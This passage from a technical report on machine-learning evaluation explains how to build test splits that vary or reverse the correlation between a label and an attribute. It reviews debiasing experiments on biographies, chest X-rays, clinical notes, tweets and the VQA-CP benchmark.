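With these counts, the test set can have at most 15,042/ρ or 2,254/(1 − ρ) examples, whichever is smaller. This limit peaks at 17,296 when ρ is 0.87, close to the pool's agreement rate of 0.88. At lower values of ρ, the male nurses run out first, and the test set shrinks quickly as ρ falls.

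A real test set would be even smaller, because it should come from the official test data, which has 99,000 biographies compared with 257,000 in the training data. If the proportions are the same, the test data would contain about 434 male nurses. The anti-correlated split could then hold about 960 examples, with only 48 in each agreeing group.

Some researchers accept smaller splits to keep them all the same size. *Learning Invariant Representations for Sentiment Analysis* (2019) limits every split by the size of the smallest group, whatever the target shares are, which would yield about 2,250 of the biographies at every ρ. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, fix the sizes in advance. They use 4,405 clinical notes from two sources to predict whether a note documents drug abuse, with the source as the attribute.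 Every training set has 2,000 notes and every test set 500. Combining 17 mixtures of the two sources with 201 strengths of the link between source and label gave 3,417 combinations, but they had enough notes for only 1,287. Equal sizes matter most for training sets, since more training data alone tends to make a classifier better.

Repeating the draw with different seeds reduces the effect of chance in which examples are selected, but doesn't eliminate it. Every draw of the anti-correlated split above contains the same 1,127 men nurses, because the pool has no others. If those men happen to be unusually easy to classify, the score will be too high for every seed. The spread between seeds therefore understates the uncertainty, especially for the scarcest group.

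### Why the shares of labels and attribute values stay fixed

Landeiro and Culotta hold P(y) and P(a) fixed so that only the link between y and a differs between their data sets. The simplest way to remove the link between "nurse" and "woman", deleting women nurses until half of the nurses are men, would also change P(y). It would leave 2,254 nurses and all 8,829 surgeons, reducing the share of nurses from 58% to 20%. A classifier that recognises surgeons better than nurses would then score higher even if it had never used gender.

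Fixed shares also limit how strong the link can be. If 90% of the examples are nurses and 90% are women, at least 80% must be women nurses, so the agreement rate cannot fall below 0.8 and the link cannot be reversed very far. With half of the examples in each category, any agreement rate from 0 to 1 is possible, provided no group is empty in the data being sampled.

Two data sets from Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, show the effect. They measure the shift as the correlation between label and attribute in the training data minus the correlation in the test data. Their 6,000 Twitter users are evenly spread over the four combinations of city and gender, so b = 0.9 gives a correlation of 0.8, b = 0.1 gives −0.8, and the shift can reach 1.6 in either direction. In their film reviews, the label is whether the review is positive and the attribute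 is whether the film is a horror film, which is true of about 18%. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the correlation is only about 0.37 even when 90% of the horror reviews are positive. The same range of b therefore produces shifts of only about 0.7, and a classifier could look more robust on the reviews simply because the shift was smaller.

### Why each person belongs in one split

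The toolkit of Tan and colleagues first puts all examples from one subject into the same split. This prevents leakage, which occurs when the training data contains information about the test examples. Notes about one patient often repeat the same history and phrases, so a classifier trained on one labelled note could recognise the patient in another and repeat the label without having learned anything about the condition.

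Landeiro and Culotta took the same precaution when they predicted US Congress members' parties from their tweets. They had 977,000 tweets from 520 members, or almost 1,900 per member, so randomly splitting the tweets would have put nearly every member in both the training and test data.

Leakage can also distort the comparison between splits. Conflicting groups are small and may come from just a few people. If the classifier has memorised those people, its accuracy on these groups will be too high. This affects the anti-correlated split most because it gives these groups the most weight.

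### Oversampling and reweighting

Subsampling discards 88% of the biographies to build the anti-correlated split. Oversampling instead repeats examples from the smaller groups. To match the 11,189 female nurses, each male nurse must appear about ten times, each female surgeon between eight and nine times, and each male surgeon one and a half times on average. The resulting uncorrelated set has 44,756 entries but covers only 21,145 people.

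Reweighting keeps every example once and multiplies its contribution to the score by its group's target share divided by its actual share. If the aim is only to remove the link and leave the shares of labels and attribute values as they were, the weight is

w(y, a) = P(y) · P(a) / P(y, a),

the adjustment by which Tan and colleagues describe balanced training sets. In the biographies, it gives each man nurse a weight of 4.47, each woman surgeon 3.99, each woman nurse 0.65 and each man surgeon 0.48.

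All three methods estimate the same average accuracy, Σ β_g · A_g, but with different precision. If m_g different examples from group g contribute, the variance of the estimate is

Σ β_g² · A_g(1 − A_g) / m_g.

Subsampling uses N · β_g examples of each group, while reweighting uses all n_g. Since n_g is at least as large as N · β_g, reweighting never has the higher variance. If the classifier is equally accurate on all four groups, a subsample would need about 20,300 examples instead of its actual 16,712 to match the reweighted pool at ρ = 0.9, about 8,500 instead of 4,508 at ρ = 0.5, and about 3,000 instead of 2,504 at ρ = 0.1. Reweighting is therefore equivalent to subsampling with almost twice as much data on the uncorrelated split, but only a fifth more on the anti-correlated one, where the scarce men nurses and women surgeons determine most of the variance under either method.

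The difference is much larger for a single agreeing group on the anti-correlated split. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 125 women nurses has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for all 11,189. The smaller sample has no advantage for measuring accuracy on women nurses.

Oversampling approaches the precision of reweighting as the number of copies grows, but it can make the standard error look too small, because copied examples add no information about the classifier. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, treating the 44,756 entries as independent would give a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, while the true figure is 0.43.

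Reweighting is therefore the better choice for calculating a score, but it doesn't produce an actual data set with the new mixture, which some methods need. For example, the adapted model of Sun and colleagues estimates the group shares from the unlabelled test inputs, so those inputs must have the intended shares. Subsampling produces such a data set, and it works with any score and any software because it doesn't need a weighted version of the formula.

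### Three ways of stating the strength of the link

Ding and colleagues set the link with a ratio,

α = P(y = 1 | a = 1) / P(y = 1 | a = 0).

For the clinical notes, this is the rate of documented drug abuse in one source divided by the rate in the other. Once P(y) and P(a) are fixed, α determines the whole mixture, because

P(y = 1 | a = 0) = P(y = 1) / (P(a = 0) + α · P(a = 1)).

If both variables are balanced and y = 1 goes with a = 1 in training, this simplifies to ρ = α/(1 + α). An α of 1 means y and a are uncorrelated, and an α of 9 means an agreement rate of 0.9.

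The ratio α lies between 0 and 1 for links in one direction, but between 1 and infinity for links in the other. A grid with equal steps therefore covers the two directions unevenly. The one Ding and colleagues use, from 0 to 10, has 20 values below 1 and 180 above it. Tan and colleagues use the base-10 logarithm of α instead, which makes the two directions symmetrical. They train at log α = −0.6, where y = 1 is four times as common for a = 0 as for a = 1. In their balanced data, this is an agreement rate of 0.8. Their test sets range from log α = −1 to 1, which corresponds to agreement rates from 0.91 to 0.09.

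The other difficulty is that, if the data is unbalanced, α depends on which label is called 1. In the same set of biographies, women are 6.9 times as likely as men to be nurses, but men are 8.3 times as likely as women to be surgeons.

Han and colleagues define the link relative to the original data. They mix the original distribution P with a balanced distribution Q:

P′(y, a) = (1 − t) · P(y, a) + t · Q(y, a).

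They also call their parameter α, but this report uses t to avoid confusion with the ratio. At t = 0 the data is unchanged, at t = 1 it is balanced, and at t = 2 the imbalance is reversed. They use the formula to resample training data with replacement, but it can also define a test set.

Q has two versions. The first, conditional balance, makes women and men equally common within each occupation and keeps each occupation's share of the data, P(y), unchanged. At t = 2, the share of women changes from 90.8% to 9.2% among nurses and from 14.8% to 85.2% among surgeons. P(a) changes, because the share of women in the whole set falls from 59% to 41%. The second version, joint balance, makes all groups equally large. For four groups, the target share at t = 2 is 0.5 minus the original share. Women nurses make up 52.9% of the pool, so their target would be −2.9%. Han and colleagues replace negative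 values with zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1, so the reversed data would contain no women nurses.

Because t is relative, the same value can produce very different correlations in different data sets. With balanced data, the correlation is multiplied by 1 − t, so setting t to 2 turns 0.8 into −0.8 but 0.02 into only −0.02. Results at t = 2 are therefore comparable between data sets only if the original correlations were equally strong.

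Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, use κ, the share of examples in the majority groups, to set the strength of the correlation in their training sets. It ranges from 0.5 for no correlation to 1 for a complete one. κ equals ρ over that range, but it can't represent a reversed correlation. If someone recodes the attribute so that the larger groups count as the majority again, a reversed set with ρ = 0.1 gets κ = 0.9, the same value as training data with ρ = 0.9, where the correlation runs in the opposite direction.

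The table translates between the measures for balanced data with an original agreement rate of 0.9.

| Split | ρ | Correlation | α | log α | t | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Uncorrelated | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.11 | −0.95 | 2 | outside the range |

### Splits without a known attribute

Subsampling by group requires someone to have named and recorded the attribute. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, let a model find the conflicting examples instead. Three of their four data sets concern natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The fourth asks whether two questions are duplicates. They remove the examples identified as conflicting from the training set and keep only such examples in the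 test set. They have three ways of identifying them:

- They train a model and record the probability it gives to the correct label after each pass through the data. The examples with the lowest average count as conflicting.
- They do the same with a model that sees only part of the input, such as the second sentence of a pair. Such a model can succeed only through accidental regularities, so the examples it finds hard are those where the regularities fail.
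- They cluster the examples by their representations. An example counts as conflicting if its label is in the minority within its cluster.

The resulting test sets contain 13% to 21% of the examples in the original ones. Comparing training sets helps to separate two sources of their difficulty. RoBERTa-large, a language model, scored 90.4% on the ordinary test set of MultiNLI, one of the inference data sets. On the test set made by clustering, it scored 71.9% after training on all the data, 71.9% after training on a random subset, and 50.5% after training on an equally large subset without conflicting examples. Because the two subsets are the same size, the 21-point difference comes from their composition. The gap between 90.4% and 71.9% is harder to interpret. The model may have used regularities in the full training data, but the selected examples may also simply be harder or have wrong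 labels.

Selecting examples because a model fails on them can produce very low scores. On ANLI, another inference data set, the model trained on all the data got 14.8% on the test set made by the first method, while guessing among three labels would get about a third right. But the splits reflect more than the weaknesses of one model. Reif and Schwartz selected the examples with a smaller RoBERTa model. When they removed the conflicting examples from the training data, DeBERTa-large, which has a different design, lost about as much accuracy as RoBERTa-large.

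Reif and Schwartz argue that balanced data hides subtle biases without removing them all, so a model that scores well on it may not be robust. They prefer to strengthen the biases in the training data and test on examples where those biases fail. One objection is that a classifier can hardly learn to ignore a regularity that its training data never contradicts. They reply that even biased examples contain other useful information, and acknowledge that real training data would usually include some counterexamples. When they put 20% of the conflicting examples back, the models recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

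These splits are better for finding unknown weaknesses than for measuring one known attribute. They don't let researchers set ρ, and a poor score doesn't show which regularity caused it.

### What subsampling cannot control

Even a low rate of errors in the recorded attribute can substantially change the correlation in a test set. Suppose the counts of nurses and surgeons are correct, but the records give the wrong gender for 5% of people in every group. The recorded "men nurses" would then include 1,071 men and 559 women, so a third of them would belong to the agreeing group. Among the recorded "women surgeons", 23% would be men. A test set built from these records with an apparent ρ of 0.1 would have a true ρ of about 0.36. The errors affect the conflicting groups most because these groups are small and people from much larger groups are wrongly recorded in them. Landeiro and Culotta, who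 inferred the gender of Twitter users from first names, discuss noise in this attribute as one of the problems they met.

As more attributes are recorded, the pool soon lacks examples for some groups. Two labels and five binary attributes give 64 groups, and a single empty group makes a balanced split impossible. Tan and colleagues point out that an attribute with many rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses, causes the same difficulty. For continuous attributes, such as exposure to pollution, they consider removing the correlation an open problem.

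Subsampling also changes the frequency of every unrecorded property that is more common in some groups than in others. If 40% of male nurses and 10% of female nurses gave anaesthetics, nurses who give anaesthetics would make up 13% of all nurses in the split with ρ = 0.9 and 37% in the split with ρ = 0.1. A classifier that confuses these nurses with surgeons would lose accuracy as ρ falls, even if it ignored gender. Its shift curve would slope upwards, like that of a classifier that relies on gender.

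In the clinical notes used by Ding and colleagues, one source consists of notes on patients with chronic pain and the other of discharge notes from intensive care. Changing how often drug abuse occurs in each source also changes the mix of patients among the positive examples. A drop in the score may therefore come from a hospital's writing habits, which are irrelevant to the label, or from patients whose drug use is harder to recognise in a note.

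A second classifier, trained on data without the link, can help separate these explanations. If its curve has the same slope, the conflicting examples are probably just harder. If its curve is flat, the first classifier's slope more likely comes from the link in its training data. This comparison is imperfect because balancing the recorded groups doesn't remove every cause of unequal accuracy. Han and colleagues trained ordinary models on tweets, with sentiment as the label and the author's dialect as the attribute. The model trained on balanced data had a larger gap between dialects than one trained on data with a slight reverse link.

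The correlation can also reverse without subsampling. Landeiro and Culotta use speeches to predict whether a Canadian member of parliament is Liberal or Conservative. The attribute is membership of the governing party. All Liberals were in government in the 36th Parliament and in opposition in the 39th, so the correlation between being Liberal and being in government changed from 1 to −1. This test is realistic, but the topics of debate and many of the speakers could also change between the two parliaments. Subsamples from a single parliament would have kept the period the same.

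## Experiments that vary the correlation and watch the score

Researchers have tested these predictions on real classifiers. Some experiments keep one classifier and change the test data, others keep the test data and change the training data, and two papers from 2026 measure the score over a range of correlations. The experiments from 2020 to 2022 used networks far smaller than today's. Model size doesn't change how a score responds to the mix of groups, but it may change how much the model relies on the attribute.

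### One classifier with opposite bias scores

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on the Bias in Bios training data and computed nine bias scores for it on each of three test sets. One test set kept the original mix of women and men. The other two had as many women as men in every occupation, one through oversampling and the other through subsampling. The classifier's design and the bias scores came from Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*.

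For each occupation, Orgad and Belinkov subtracted the men's rate from the women's. They summarised the 28 gaps in two ways, by adding up their absolute values and by correlating them with the share of women in each occupation's training data. The table gives eight of the nine scores.

| Score | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
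| False positive rate, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| True positive rate, sum of gaps | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Precision, sum of gaps | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The scores for the true positive rate hardly moved, since balancing the genders doesn't change the proportion of women nurses the classifier recognises, but the correlation for precision changed sign. Someone who looked only at precision would conclude from the original test set that the classifier works better for women in occupations with many women, and from the balanced sets that it works worse for them there.

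The paper's appendix explains the reversal by two opposing effects. Nursing is so common among women in the original test set that most women whom the classifier calls nurses really are nurses, which keeps precision for women high. The classifier also calls too many women nurses, which lowers that precision. Balancing the test set removes only the first effect.

The hypothetical classifier from the discussion of scores behaves the same way. It recognises 96% of women nurses and 70% of men nurses, and it mislabels 20% of women surgeons and 6% of men surgeons as nurses. If the test set has the same group proportions as the training data, 97.6% of the women it labels as nurses are nurses, compared with 63.6% of the men, a gap of +34 points. If the four groups are equal in size, the figures are 82.8% for women and 92.1% for men, a gap of −9 points.

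The last three scores in the table compare whole probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Independence compares the predictions for each gender with the predictions for everyone. It fell almost to zero because women and men in the balanced sets have the same occupations.

Separation makes this comparison among people with the same true occupation, for example between men who are nurses and all nurses. It was less stable than the true positive rate, which is also computed within an occupation, and fell from 2.27 to 0.23 and 0.35. The appendix defines the score but doesn't explain the fall. Part of the reason is that 91% of nurses in the original data are women, so the predictions for all nurses closely resemble those for women and differ greatly from those for men. In a balanced set, they lie halfway between.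 With only two possible predictions, "nurse" and "not a nurse", the hypothetical classifier's two divergences add up to 0.27 with the original mix and 0.13 after balancing, although its error rates are the same. Halving the score is not nearly enough to account for a tenfold fall, and the rest remains unexplained.

Sufficiency compares the true occupations of women and men who receive the same prediction. Like precision, it depends on the mix. It fell to 0.74 on the oversampled set and rose to 9.15 on the subsampled one, even though both have equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The two sets differ in size and in how common each occupation is. Small sample size can't be the main cause of the high score, although small samples tend to inflate divergences because chance differences count as bias. Orgad and colleagues tested all their biography models on a subsampled set, where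 a classifier also trained on subsampled data scored only 1.22, compared with 9.45 for the ordinary classifier.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets for measuring bias. This is good advice for comparing classifiers, but an employer who wants to know how often the prediction "nurse" is right for male candidates needs the precision measured on the actual mix of candidates. They also recommend reporting many scores or justifying the choice of one. Of the 36 papers on debiasing that they reviewed, all but two reported at most three bias scores for any practical task, so a reversal like the one in precision could easily go unnoticed.

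### How far scores fall when the link reverses

In 2021, Gowda and colleagues measured how much damage a correlation in the training data does as it strengthens. One of their data sets combined chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford. The label was atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the attribute was the hospital. In the training data, between 65% and 95% of the patients with a collapse came from one hospital, and the same percentage of the other patients came from the other hospital.

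They trained two models on these skewed data, one using only the images and one using the hospital as an additional input. They then trained two debiased models. For the first, they repeated images from the smaller groups until hospital and label were independent. For the second, they used causal bootstrapping, which draws training examples with weights derived from a diagram of how the data arose. In this simple case, an image's weight is inversely proportional to how common its label is at its hospital, so the two methods do nearly the same thing. The table shows the AUROC of all four models after training with a 95% link.

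| Model | Uncorrelated | Anti-correlated | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, images only | 0.581 | 0.091 | 0.643 |
| Ordinary, images and hospital | 0.593 | 0.075 | not applicable |
| Debiased by repeating images | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.746 |
| Debiased by causal bootstrapping | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.740 |

The ordinary models did well on the correlated split, though Gowda and colleagues plot those results without giving exact figures. On the anti-correlated split, the same models did far worse than guessing. When the images-only model scored a random patient with a collapse and a random patient without one, it gave the patient with the collapse the higher score only 9% of the time. The debiased models scored about the same on every split.

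A short calculation shows how heavily the images-only model must have relied on the hospital. Imagine a classifier that scores every image from one hospital above every image from the other, and that has an AUROC of w within each hospital. For a pair of patients, one with a collapse and one without, there are three possibilities:

- With probability ρ², each patient comes from the hospital that goes with their label in training, and the classifier always ranks the pair correctly.
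- With probability (1 − ρ)², each comes from the opposite hospital, and the classifier always ranks the pair wrongly.
- With probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), both come from the same hospital, and the classifier ranks the pair correctly with probability w.

Together this gives

AUROC = ρ² + 2ρ(1 − ρ) · w.

The images-only model's score of 0.643 on X-rays from the third source is a rough estimate of w. With that value, the formula predicts scores of 0.96 at ρ = 0.95, 0.57 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.06 at ρ = 0.05. The measured scores were only slightly higher than predicted at ρ = 0.5 (0.581) and ρ = 0.05 (0.091), so the model sorted the images mainly by hospital. This would also explain why it did better on an unfamiliar source than on the uncorrelated split, because differences between hospitals can't affect the ranking when all the images come from one place.

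Weaker links did less damage. Gowda and colleagues ran the same test on other images, including portraits, tissue slides and satellite photographs. With a 95% link, the ordinary model's score fell most from the uncorrelated split to the anti-correlated split on tasks that were hard even without bias. An easy attribute improves training accuracy more when the label is hard to recognise.

Skin-lesion photographs contain several such attributes at once. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast*, studied seven artefacts, such as hairs, rulers and dark corners, that should not affect the diagnosis. They built "trap sets", in which the training data exaggerate the links between artefacts and diagnosis and the test data reverse them. They concluded that the debiasing methods of the time were not ready to solve the problem.

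### When only part of the bias is on record

Repeating examples from the smaller groups requires a record of the attribute that defines those groups. Gowda and colleagues therefore simulated data with two attributes linked to the label and treated only one of them as known. Balancing the known attribute left the other linked to the label, and performance fell by more than 24% on the uncorrelated and anti-correlated splits.

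Causal bootstrapping scored about the same on every split because it used extra information, a mediator. This is a variable through which the label affects the input, such as a biomarker that a disease raises and that in turn changes how the X-ray looks. The method depends on the hidden attribute having no effect on the mediator except through the label. To build the training examples for label c, it draws each example n with a weight proportional to

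P(z_n | y = c) / P(z_n | a_n, y_n),

where z_n is the example's mediator value, a_n its known attribute and y_n its original label. It then gives every example drawn in this way the label c. An X-ray from a patient without the disease can thus become a positive example if the biomarker has a value typical of the disease. This breaks the link between label and hidden attribute, because the mediator now determines which images go with which label.

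Gowda and colleagues also ran the X-ray experiment with the hospital hidden and a simulated mediator added. Causal bootstrapping then scored 0.736 on the uncorrelated split and 0.739 on the anti-correlated one, while the images-only model scored 0.590 and 0.171. A model that received the mediator and the hospital as extra inputs scored 0.893 and 0.665, so it still lost 23 points between the two splits. It also needs the mediator for every new patient.

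These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulated mediator matched the label 95% of the time, and the label affected the choice of image only through the mediator. But a real biomarker may capture only part of a disease's effect on an X-ray, and the hidden attribute may affect the biomarker directly. Researchers can't rule out that direct effect from the data alone if they never recorded the attribute.

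### Which debiasing methods hold up

Han and colleagues did the converse experiment in 2022, keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data. They used the biographies and the sentiment tweets, where dialect is the attribute. Their eight debiasing methods were:

- downsampling, or subsampling until the attribute values are equally common within each label
- reweighting by group
- FairBatch, which adjusts during training how often it draws examples from each group
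- a within-label penalty, which penalises differences in loss between groups with the same label
- a global penalty, which penalises differences between each group's loss and the overall loss
- adversarial removal with one adversary
- adversarial removal with several adversaries that must learn different things
- the iterative projection method of Ravfogel and colleagues.

| What varied in the training data | Stable or best methods | Problems |
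|---|---|---|
| Tweets: strength and direction of the link, with equally common labels | all except projection | the baseline and projection changed with the link |
| Tweets: the link, with 90% positive tweets | downsampling, reweighting and the global penalty kept the gap between dialects steady | the gap varied for the other five |
| Tweets: share of positive tweets, with a 90% link | reweighting and the global penalty were the most accurate | the accuracy of the others depended on the share |
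| Biographies: the link, from original to reversed | all except projection kept the gender gap steady | downsampling lost accuracy |
| Biographies: the link and the shares of occupations | the global penalty did best | FairBatch failed when groups were nearly empty |

Reweighting and the global penalty were the most dependable methods on the tweets, where they handled both unequal labels and the correlation. On the biographies, when only the correlation varied, the two adversarial methods had the smallest gender gaps. According to Han and colleagues, this is because these methods ignore the label, so having 28 occupations doesn't make their task harder. The stability on the tweets may come partly from the validation data, which stayed balanced whatever the training data looked like.

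Projection was the least stable method in these tests but the best in a third task, predicting a numerical rating of the emotion in Facebook posts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ratings, compared with 0.63 for the baseline, and it also had the smallest difference between women and men. Han and colleagues suspect that the more complex methods overfitted this small data set. Downsampling left so little data that the resulting model's predictions had no correlation with the ratings.

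Balancing the training data performed clearly best in a larger comparison from 2026. Tan and colleagues tested eighteen of the nineteen algorithms they implemented in their toolkit on six text data sets. In three data sets, the attribute was the source of the text, such as one of two hospitals. In the others, it was a patient's sex, whether a comment mentions Black people, or whether a text is fiction. They fine-tuned BERT, a small, old language model, on data with an agreement rate of 0.8 and tested it on data with a rate of 0.2. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random settings and repeated the best one with five random seeds.

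Their main score is the lower of the accuracies for the two attribute values. They call it worst-group accuracy, but their groups appear to be the two attribute values, not the four combinations of label and attribute. Each column of the table averages this score over three data sets.

| Algorithm | Attribute is the source | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Upsampling | 0.64 | 0.56 |
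| Downsampling | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LISA | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| The other thirteen | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.42 |

Both runners-up also use balanced data in some form. Deep feature reweighting trains a model as usual and then retrains its last layer on a balanced subset. LISA trains on blends of two examples that share either the label or the attribute value, which tends to balance the groups. Adversarial removal, with averages of 0.57 and 0.34, did no better than the baseline on the first three data sets and worse on the others.

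Group DRO had the same averages as the baseline, but this is weak evidence against the method of Sagawa and colleagues. The toolkit's version minimises the loss for the worse of the two attribute values. With balanced labels and an agreement rate of 0.8, the label agrees with the attribute in 80% of the examples with each value. A classifier that relies on the attribute can therefore have a low loss for both values.

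Tan and colleagues left the nineteenth algorithm, backdoor adjustment, out of the main comparison because its designers didn't intend it for fine-tuned neural networks. With default settings, it scored 0.52 on the clinical notes about drug abuse, compared with 0.83 for the baseline.

In the same experiment, downsampling raised the AUPRC for all examples together on the anti-correlated split, from 0.69 to 0.76 in the first three data sets and from 0.51 to 0.71 in the other three. The AUPRC calculated separately for each attribute value and then averaged barely changed, going from 0.74 to 0.73 in the first three and staying at 0.69 in the other three. The ordinary model was thus about as good as the debiased one at ranking texts from the same source. This suggests that balancing mainly improves comparisons between texts from different sources, where the attribute had pushed the ordinary model's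 scores apart, as with the X-rays from two hospitals.

### Measuring the whole curve

An anti-correlated split gives only one point on the shift curve. Tan and colleagues also tested the ordinary models at several values of log α from −1 to 1. Accuracy for the worse attribute value changed almost linearly with log α. In the three data sets with different sources, a straight line explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation. The score on the correlated split predicted this accuracy much less well, because models that differed only in their random seed could score similarly there but very differently after a shift.

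The near-straight line fits the earlier algebra, because accuracy there is linear in ρ, and ρ is almost linear in log α over most of this range. The line also supports reading the "groups" as attribute values, because accuracy on a single combination of label and attribute wouldn't change with the mix, apart from sampling error.

Tan and colleagues suggest that users fit such a line before deployment and then estimate accuracy from the α of incoming data. But measuring α requires labels for at least some incoming examples, and the estimate assumes that the classifier's accuracy on each group stays the same.

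Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, turn the curve into scores for comparing methods. They use the toolkit to build their test sets. Writing s(α) for the AUPRC at a given α, they define:

- the reversed-link score, s(1/α_train), which is the AUPRC when the training link is exactly reversed
- the absolute slope, |β|, from fitting the line s = β₀ + β · log α to the results
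- the area under the shift curve, which is the average of s(α) over the tested range of log α
- the adjusted integral, which is the average of |s(α_train) − s(α)| plus 1 − s(α_train), with lower values being better.

They applied these scores to methods that debias a language model through soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of trainable vectors placed before the input, while the model stays fixed. Prompt arithmetic trains one soft prompt to predict the label and another to predict the attribute. It then combines the changes from the two runs, scaling the second to cancel the attribute's influence. The linear version trains both prompts on a linear approximation of the model, which makes the two changes easier to separate but limits what the model can learn. The hybrid version, which Sheng and colleagues propose, trains the label prompt on the full model and only the attribute prompt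 on a linear approximation.

The table shows results for GPT-2 after training with α = 0.2. In MIMIC, the model uses clinical notes to predict whether a patient dies in hospital, and the attribute is the patient's sex. In Civil Comments, it predicts whether a comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether the comment mentions Black people.

| Data set | Method | Reversed-link score | Absolute slope | Area under the curve |
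|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Prompt arithmetic | 0.413 | 0.225 | 0.565 |
| MIMIC | Linear version | **0.511** | **0.010** | 0.526 |
| MIMIC | Hybrid version | 0.443 | 0.169 | **0.567** |
| Civil Comments | Prompt arithmetic | 0.534 | 0.271 | 0.748 |
| Civil Comments | Linear version | 0.536 | **0.029** | 0.552 |
| Civil Comments | Hybrid version | **0.788** | 0.073 | **0.847** |

On MIMIC, the linear version is the best method at the reversed link and the worst on average because it does little better than random guessing. Half of the examples are positive, so random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.5 at every α. The linear version scores 0.511, and it comes first at the reversed link only because the other two methods do worse than guessing there. On Civil Comments, it has by far the flattest curve, but its average of 0.552 is also close to chance, while the hybrid version reaches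 0.847.

The same pattern appears in all ten combinations of five data sets and two training links. The linear version had the flattest curve in six of them and the lowest average in all ten. A small slope alone is therefore little evidence that a method works, since a classifier that guesses at random has a slope of zero.

The new scores also carry overlapping information. If the curve is a straight line and the tested range is symmetric around log α = 0, its average equals its value in the middle, which is the score on the uncorrelated split. The reversed-link score is this average minus the slope times the distance from the middle, which is log 5, or about 0.7. For prompt arithmetic on MIMIC, this predicts 0.565 − 0.7 × 0.225 = 0.41, and the measured value is 0.413. For the hybrid version on Civil Comments, it predicts 0.80, and the measured value is 0.788. When the curve is nearly straight,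 the area under it adds little to an ordinary uncorrelated test, but the full curve is still useful for checking whether it is straight.

The adjusted integral adds even less information. If the model scores highest at the training link, |s(α_train) − s(α)| equals s(α_train) − s(α). The two terms containing s(α_train) then cancel, leaving 1 minus the area under the curve. For prompt arithmetic on MIMIC, this gives 1 − 0.565 = 0.435, close to the reported adjusted integral of 0.442.

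Reversing the training link can change the results a lot. On the drug-abuse notes, the hybrid version had a reversed-link score of 0.919 after training with α = 0.2, but only 0.654 after training with α = 5. Tan and colleagues trained with a link in only one direction and advise others to test both directions.

The benefit of debiasing may also shrink in larger models. Sheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on the drug-abuse notes and a hate-speech data set, using three sizes of Qwen3, a more recent language model. With 1.7 billion parameters, the hybrid version raised the average AUPRC from 0.807 to 0.845. With 8 billion parameters, the hybrid version scored 0.912 and plain prompt arithmetic scored 0.913.

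## An audit of a benchmark with reversed answers: VQA-CP

For several years, researchers in visual question answering (VQA) used an anti-correlated split as their standard test of debiasing. A VQA model answers a question about an image, such as "What color is the dog?" Most researchers treat this task as classification, with a fixed list of a thousand or more answers as the labels.

The wording of a question often predicts its answer. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, tested a method that never sees the image and always gives the most common training answer for the question's first few words. It scored 71% on the yes/no questions of VQA v1, an early data set of photographs with questions written by people. VQA v2 weakens this pattern by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers, but the same method still scored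 64%.

### How VQA-CP reverses the answers

Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged both data sets into new ones called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The answer is the label, and the attribute is the question type, meaning the opening words, such as "how many" or "what color is". They built the new splits as follows:

1. They merged the original training and validation questions.
2. They put all questions with the same type and the same answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white".
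3. They assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, until the test set held about a third of the data. They chose the training groups to cover as many of the words in the test groups as possible.

VQA-CP puts all questions that share a type and an answer in either the training set or the test set. An answer that is correct for a question type in training is therefore incorrect for that type in testing, except where annotators disagreed. If a type has only two answers, and "no" goes to training while "yes" goes to testing, the reversal is complete. This happened to questions beginning "is there a" in the first version, and every model's accuracy on them fell by about 70%.

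Overall scores fell too. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, trained separately on each dataset, scored 59.7% on VQA v2 and 36.3% on VQA-CP v2. Stacked attention networks, a widely used model, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%. They scored slightly higher than neural module networks on VQA v2 but 2.5 points lower on VQA-CP v2. The training and test images come from the same source, so these drops are good evidence that the models relied on the question type.

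### Three practices that undermined the test

A large drop shows that an ordinary model relies on the attribute, but a high score after debiasing is harder to interpret. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examined the methods developed for VQA-CP and found three problems.

Most of the methods relied on knowing how the test set was made. Some discouraged the model from giving any answer that the question alone suggested. Others used the question type directly, and one of these took it from the annotations that had defined the split. For many question types, the answer frequencies in training and testing are roughly inverses of each other, so avoiding the usual training answer works well. This strategy would not work on data with a different bias, such as a link between answers and objects in the image.

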